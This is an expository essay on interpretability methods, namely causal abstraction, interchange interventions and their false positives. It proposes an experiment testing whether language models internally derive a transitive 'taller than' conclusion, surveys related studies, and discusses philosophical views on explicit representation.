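Causal abstraction is a theory of what it takes for a network to carry out a particular algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or both pairs differ. An obvious algorithm has three steps:

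1. Decide whether the first two objects are the same.
2. Decide whether the second two objects are the same.
3. Answer "yes" if steps 1 and 2 gave the same result.

Suppose that each object is a 0 or a 1, and that a network has two units for each pair, with the values

max(0, first − second) and max(0, second − first).

Both units are 0 when the objects match, and one of them is 1 when they differ. For the input 1, 1, 1, 0, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the network outputs "no".

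A researcher can test whether the network follows the algorithm with an interchange intervention, which replaces part of one run with the corresponding part of another. For example, the first pair differs in the input 1, 0, 0, 0. The researcher copies the values of the first pair's two units from that run into the run on 1, 1, 1, 0 and lets the network finish. If those units hold the result of step 1, the network should now treat both pairs as different and answer "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such replacements after which the network's answer matches the one the algorithm would give after the corresponding replacement.

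Trained networks rarely reserve units for one step. Geiger and other colleagues found no separate groups of units for the two comparisons in a network that had learned this task. They did find the steps after rotating the network's vectors, which replaces each unit's value with a weighted sum of the units' values. The rotation is learned by a method called distributed alignment search, which adjusts it until swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts, so the search is biased towards the hypothesis under test.

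### When the translation does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak conditions every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different vectors and that, at every layer, some vector leads to each possible answer. Because each vector then identifies its input, the translation can label the vector with whatever value the algorithm needs. After a swap, the translation can convert the new labels back into a vector that happens to produce the right answer.

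Their experiments show that training can find such translations. In one task, the model should complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate step, which records whether the giver was named first or second. With a flexible translation, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, although they could not do the task. Untrained networks reached over 80% on the equality task. An algorithm that simply copied the first object was harder to fit and stayed at about 50%.

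Linear translations gave more sensible results on the sentences about Juana and Kristi. For the largest model, their accuracy rose as the model learned the task and was nearly perfect only at the end of training. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a linear translation may learn part of the task itself.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised an older version of this problem. They argued that, on a simple enough theory of computation, an ordinary object such as a rock runs every program, because someone can label its successive states with those of the program. Chalmers replied in 1996 that, to run a program, an object must also have separate parts whose causal relations match those of the program. Geiger and colleagues regard the 2025 theorem as an even stronger triviality argument, because interchange interventions already test causal relations and an unrestricted translation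 still passes these tests.

Geiger and colleagues accept that such networks implement all these algorithms in a minimal sense, but deny that every implementation explains what the network does. A good explanation should predict behaviour beyond what was used to construct it. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing the results of two comparisons, the child should also solve it with arrows that point up or down. A child who fails with arrows represents sameness only for some kinds of object.

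Sutter and colleagues also see a role for generalisation. A flexible translation they trained on sentences with some names had low accuracy on sentences with other names. Generalisation is a practical standard for sentence-like states too, because a reusable part for *Juana* should work in sentences other than those used to find it.

### A false positive from a linear translation

The problem remains even if researchers use only linear translations. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a linear translation to find a rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, so "The woman next to the counter" would continue with "are". The small language model Pythia-1b doesn't follow this rule, but swapping the supposed gender state changed its verbs as the rule predicts.

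Two numbers are enough to show how this can happen. Let *d* be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let *s* control the verb, with negative values for "is" and positive values for "are". Both subjects are singular, so the man's vector (*d*, *s*) is (−1, −1) and the woman's is (1, −1). Now translate each vector into

*z* = *d* and *w* = *s* − *d*.

The man has *z* = −1 and *w* = 0. If a researcher replaces his *z* with the woman's, which is 1, and translates back, *d* becomes 1 and *s* becomes *w* + *z* = 1, so the model should now write "are". But gender never affects *s* in the model's own calculation, and the translation introduced the connection between them.

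A more worrying example concerns addition, because the false result would have been believable. The translation appeared to find a state in Llama-3.1-8B that records whether to carry a one. Giving 27 + 64 the carry state from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81, and edits of this kind were very effective. Yet removing the two dimensions that the translation had found only lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. (This is strong evidence rather than proof that the model doesn't use them, since models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.)

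Sutter and colleagues also checked where unedited vectors lie. For a genuine feature, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, each unedited vector already lies in the region that produces the matching output. In the example with two numbers, the edited vector is (1, 1), but the actual vector for "woman" is (1, −1), so the edit has not put the model in the state that "woman" normally produces.

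### What to decide before looking

These results suggest four things that researchers should fix before they collect any data:

- The permitted translation, including the layers and words where it applies. A linear one is a sensible default. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions doesn't say where the network represents each variable.
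- Controls on untrained networks. If the same fitting procedure works on a copy of the model with random weights, its success on the trained model proves little.
- Combinations to withhold. The probe and the edits must work on pairs of names that played no part in fitting them.
- At least one rival hypothesis that predicts a different result. Good accuracy can't favour inner sentences over a rival that predicts the same accuracy.

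### Ann, Bo and Cy

The design below is an illustration and not a published study. A language model processes this passage:

"Ann is taller than Dee. Dee is taller than Cy. Bo is taller than Cy. Here is a question about them."

The passage implies that Ann is taller than Cy without stating it, and implies nothing about Ann and Bo. In a model that processes text from left to right, the vectors up to the end of the passage can't depend on the question that comes later. If they contain the conclusion about Ann and Cy, the model must have drawn it before reading the question. The model might draw the conclusion only when the question requires it, so the researchers should repeat the measurements after the question but before the answer.

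They also have to make sure that the probe doesn't draw the conclusion itself. A linear probe could do so if Dee were always the person in between, since it would only have to check that both premises are present. The researchers should therefore use a second intermediate person, Eve, in some passages. Let *AD* be what "Ann is taller than Dee" contributes to the probe's score, and similarly for the other premises. Then

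(*AD* + *DC*) + (*AE* + *EC*) = (*AD* + *EC*) + (*AE* + *DC*).

Only the two passages on the left settle whether Ann is taller than Cy. A probe that only added up a separate contribution from each premise could not score both of these passages higher than both on the right. If a linear probe separates the left pair from the right pair, the network must already have combined the premises in some way.

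At least four hypotheses could explain correct answers:

- Bound statement: the model forms a state for "Ann is taller than Cy" from reusable parts for Ann, Cy and the relation, each tied to its role.
- Inner scale: the model gives each person a position, such as 3 for Ann, 2 for Dee, 2 for Bo and 1 for Cy, and compares positions when asked.
- Atomic code: the model forms a state for the whole conclusion that shares no parts with the states for other conclusions.
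- No shared state: the model works from the premises separately for each kind of question.

| Test | Bound statement | Inner scale | Atomic code | No shared state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding before the answer | A probe trained on other pairs finds who is taller | A probe finds one position per person | A probe works only for pairs in its training | A probe finds the premises but no conclusion |
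| Swapping the roles of Ann and Cy | Only answers about Ann and Cy reverse | Some answers about Dee and Bo change too | A swap based on other pairs has no reliable effect | No swap works without changing the premises |
| Differently worded questions | One edit changes all the answers | One edit changes all the answers | Replacing the whole state changes all the answers | Each wording needs its own edit |
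| Ann or Bo? | No preference | A preference for Ann | No preference | No preference |
| Removing what the probe found | Only this conclusion suffers, but removing the part for *taller* affects every pair | All height comparisons suffer | Only this conclusion suffers, and no part affects other pairs | No conclusion suffers unless the premises do |

The swap is the best test for distinguishing a bound statement from a scale. If the model uses a scale, exchanging Ann and Cy moves Ann to position 1 and Cy to position 3. The model should then answer that Ann is shorter than Dee and that Cy is taller than Bo, both of which contradict the passage. If the conclusion is a separate bound statement, the model should answer both comparisons as it did before the swap.

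The question about Ann and Bo is a weaker test. Models may be biased toward whoever the passage mentions first, so researchers would have to average over different names and orders. A more elaborate scale could also give Bo a range of positions instead of a single point, in which case it would also predict no preference.

Asking differently worded questions can show whether a model's answers share a cause. Suppose an edit changes the answer to each of four questions 70% of the time, including "Who is taller, Ann or Cy?" and "If they line up with the shorter one in front, who is in front?" If the model computes the answers independently, all four should change in only 0.7⁴ ≈ 24% of cases. If they all depend on one state, all four could change in close to 70% of cases. That state could still be an atomic code, which only the withheld pairs can rule out. A probe that has to place two names in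 two roles would be right half the time by guessing, which is the 1/*n*! baseline for *n* = 2.

A failure to find the conclusion could mean only that the permitted translation was too narrow. The passage therefore includes a stated fact for comparison, that Bo is taller than Cy. If the method can find that fact and swap its roles but can't do the same for the conclusion about Ann and Cy, the failure is evidence about derived conclusions. Removing the conclusion also requires a precaution, because the model can derive it again from the premises. Researchers could stop later words from attending to the premises, though this might also damage other answers.

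### What published studies have filled in

The inner scale has the most direct support. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) reports that a small transformer, trained only on neighbouring pairs from an order of seven items, could then compare more distant pairs with above-chance accuracy. It did better when the items were further apart, as people often do, and when a pair included the top or bottom item. Those two items win or lose every comparison, so a model can get their pairs right without reasoning about the items in between.

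Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, found that the vectors for such items lay along a single dimension in almost exactly the right order. Even when a model made no mistakes, its confidence grew with the distance between two items. A pretrained language model had a similar line for sizes and digits, and a circle for months. These results fill the scale's decoding cell, and we would expect the effect of distance if the models compare positions. But the small models learned their orders during training, while Ann, Bo and Cy appear only in the prompt. The orders the models learned were also complete, so they had no unordered pair like Ann and Bo.

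*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) uses a task closer to the design here. Each model gets eight comparisons in the prompt, in random order, which together rank nine items. The questions never involve the top or bottom item, which removes the easiest shortcut. But the model gets the question before the comparisons as well as after them, so it could compute only that answer from the start. A test for shared conclusions should give the question only after the comparisons.

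McCoy and colleagues ran the role-swap test of variable binding for stated content by editing GPT-OSS. Their results on withheld combinations count against an atomic code, which would have a separate pattern for each combination of concept and role, such as *cats-as-subject* and *cats-as-object*. They also argue that such a code would require a model to learn an enormous vocabulary of patterns, but this objection is weaker for conclusions about a few people in one passage.

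*Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), an unfinished student paper, tries to test whether a model uses the same internal state to apply a rule and to state it. A small Llama 3.1 model learned a rule such as "blue or a circle" from examples, classified a new object and then stated the rule. If it used the same state for both tasks, edits to its internal state that changed the classification should often have changed the stated rule too. In single runs on two rules, they never did. Swapping the model's "True" or "False" answer before it stated the rule changed the stated rule about 90% of the time, so the model seems to have composed its explanation to fit its answer.

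This result belongs in the "no shared state" column, in the row for different questions, but it is weak evidence. The researchers ran the edits once per rule, and small models were poor at classifying objects and stating the rule together. The paper also proposes a useful test for logical operators, with results still to come. A model could treat "yellow or a circle, but not both" as a single operation or build it as

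(yellow or circle) and not (yellow and circle).

For a yellow circle, both brackets are true, so the rule is false. If the model has a separate state for the second bracket, changing only that state to false should make the model accept the yellow circle. If the model computes the rule in a single operation, it has no such state to change. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Yukang Yang and colleagues, which found mechanisms in language models that turn particular items into abstract variables, infer a rule over those variables and apply it to a new item.

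None of these results fills the most important cells, which are for experiments that swap the roles in a conclusion the model derived from its prompt. The *spider* and *ant* experiments edited a derived concept, but there was only one animal and no roles to swap.

### What would count against each view

Finding an inner scale, or no shared state, would support the view that sentence-like states are unnecessary. On a scale, "Ann is taller than Cy" follows from their two positions, so no distinct state expresses it. Heights suit a scale unusually well, so researchers should repeat the test with relations that don't. For example, if Ann is Dee's sister and Dee is Cy's mother, then Ann is Cy's aunt, and no ranking of the three people can express that. If researchers found a bound statement about Ann and Cy in such cases, and swaps worked for withheld names, that would be strong evidence against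 the view that networks do without sentence-like states.

The view that networks implement symbols makes the most exact predictions. A symbolic rule that combines two "taller than" statements works the same way whoever the people are, so errors that depend on the similarity of the names' vectors or the difference in the people's heights would count against this view. Its defenders could blame noise, so they should say beforehand how many errors they would accept. They could also test whether the network removes noise, as a chip does. If it does, later layers should bring a slightly disturbed state for "Ann is taller than Cy" back towards its original value.

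It would count against the view that networks only approximate symbols if the swaps worked perfectly and the network corrected such disturbances, because little about the network would then be approximate. It would also count against the view if shared parts predicted the effects of edits no better than a separate code for each combination. Between these extremes, the view is testable only if it predicts the errors, for example that swaps fail more often when two role vectors overlap.

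### Disagreements that would remain

Decoding alone is weak evidence that a network represents something. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) imagine throwing letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it. The edits in the table test more than whether information can be decoded, but two researchers could agree on every result and still disagree about whether the network represents the conclusion explicitly.

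An experiment might find that the parts of "Ann is taller than Cy" are reusable and have the predicted effects, but are added together in one vector. Someone who thinks, like Fodor and McLaughlin, that real parts must be physically separate would deny that the vector contains a statement. If the name, the relation and the roles are instead stored at the positions of different words, someone could object that there is no single state to call explicit.

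A similar question is whether a conclusion counts as explicit because the network can produce it quickly. Suppose the vectors at the end of the passage hold only the premises, but the next two layers reliably produce the conclusion whenever a question needs it. On Kirsh's view, the conclusion can be called fairly explicit before those layers run, because it is quick to reach. Steiner would say it becomes explicit only when a distinct state carries it. More measurements could show when that state appears, but Kirsh and Steiner could both accept the result without changing their definitions.
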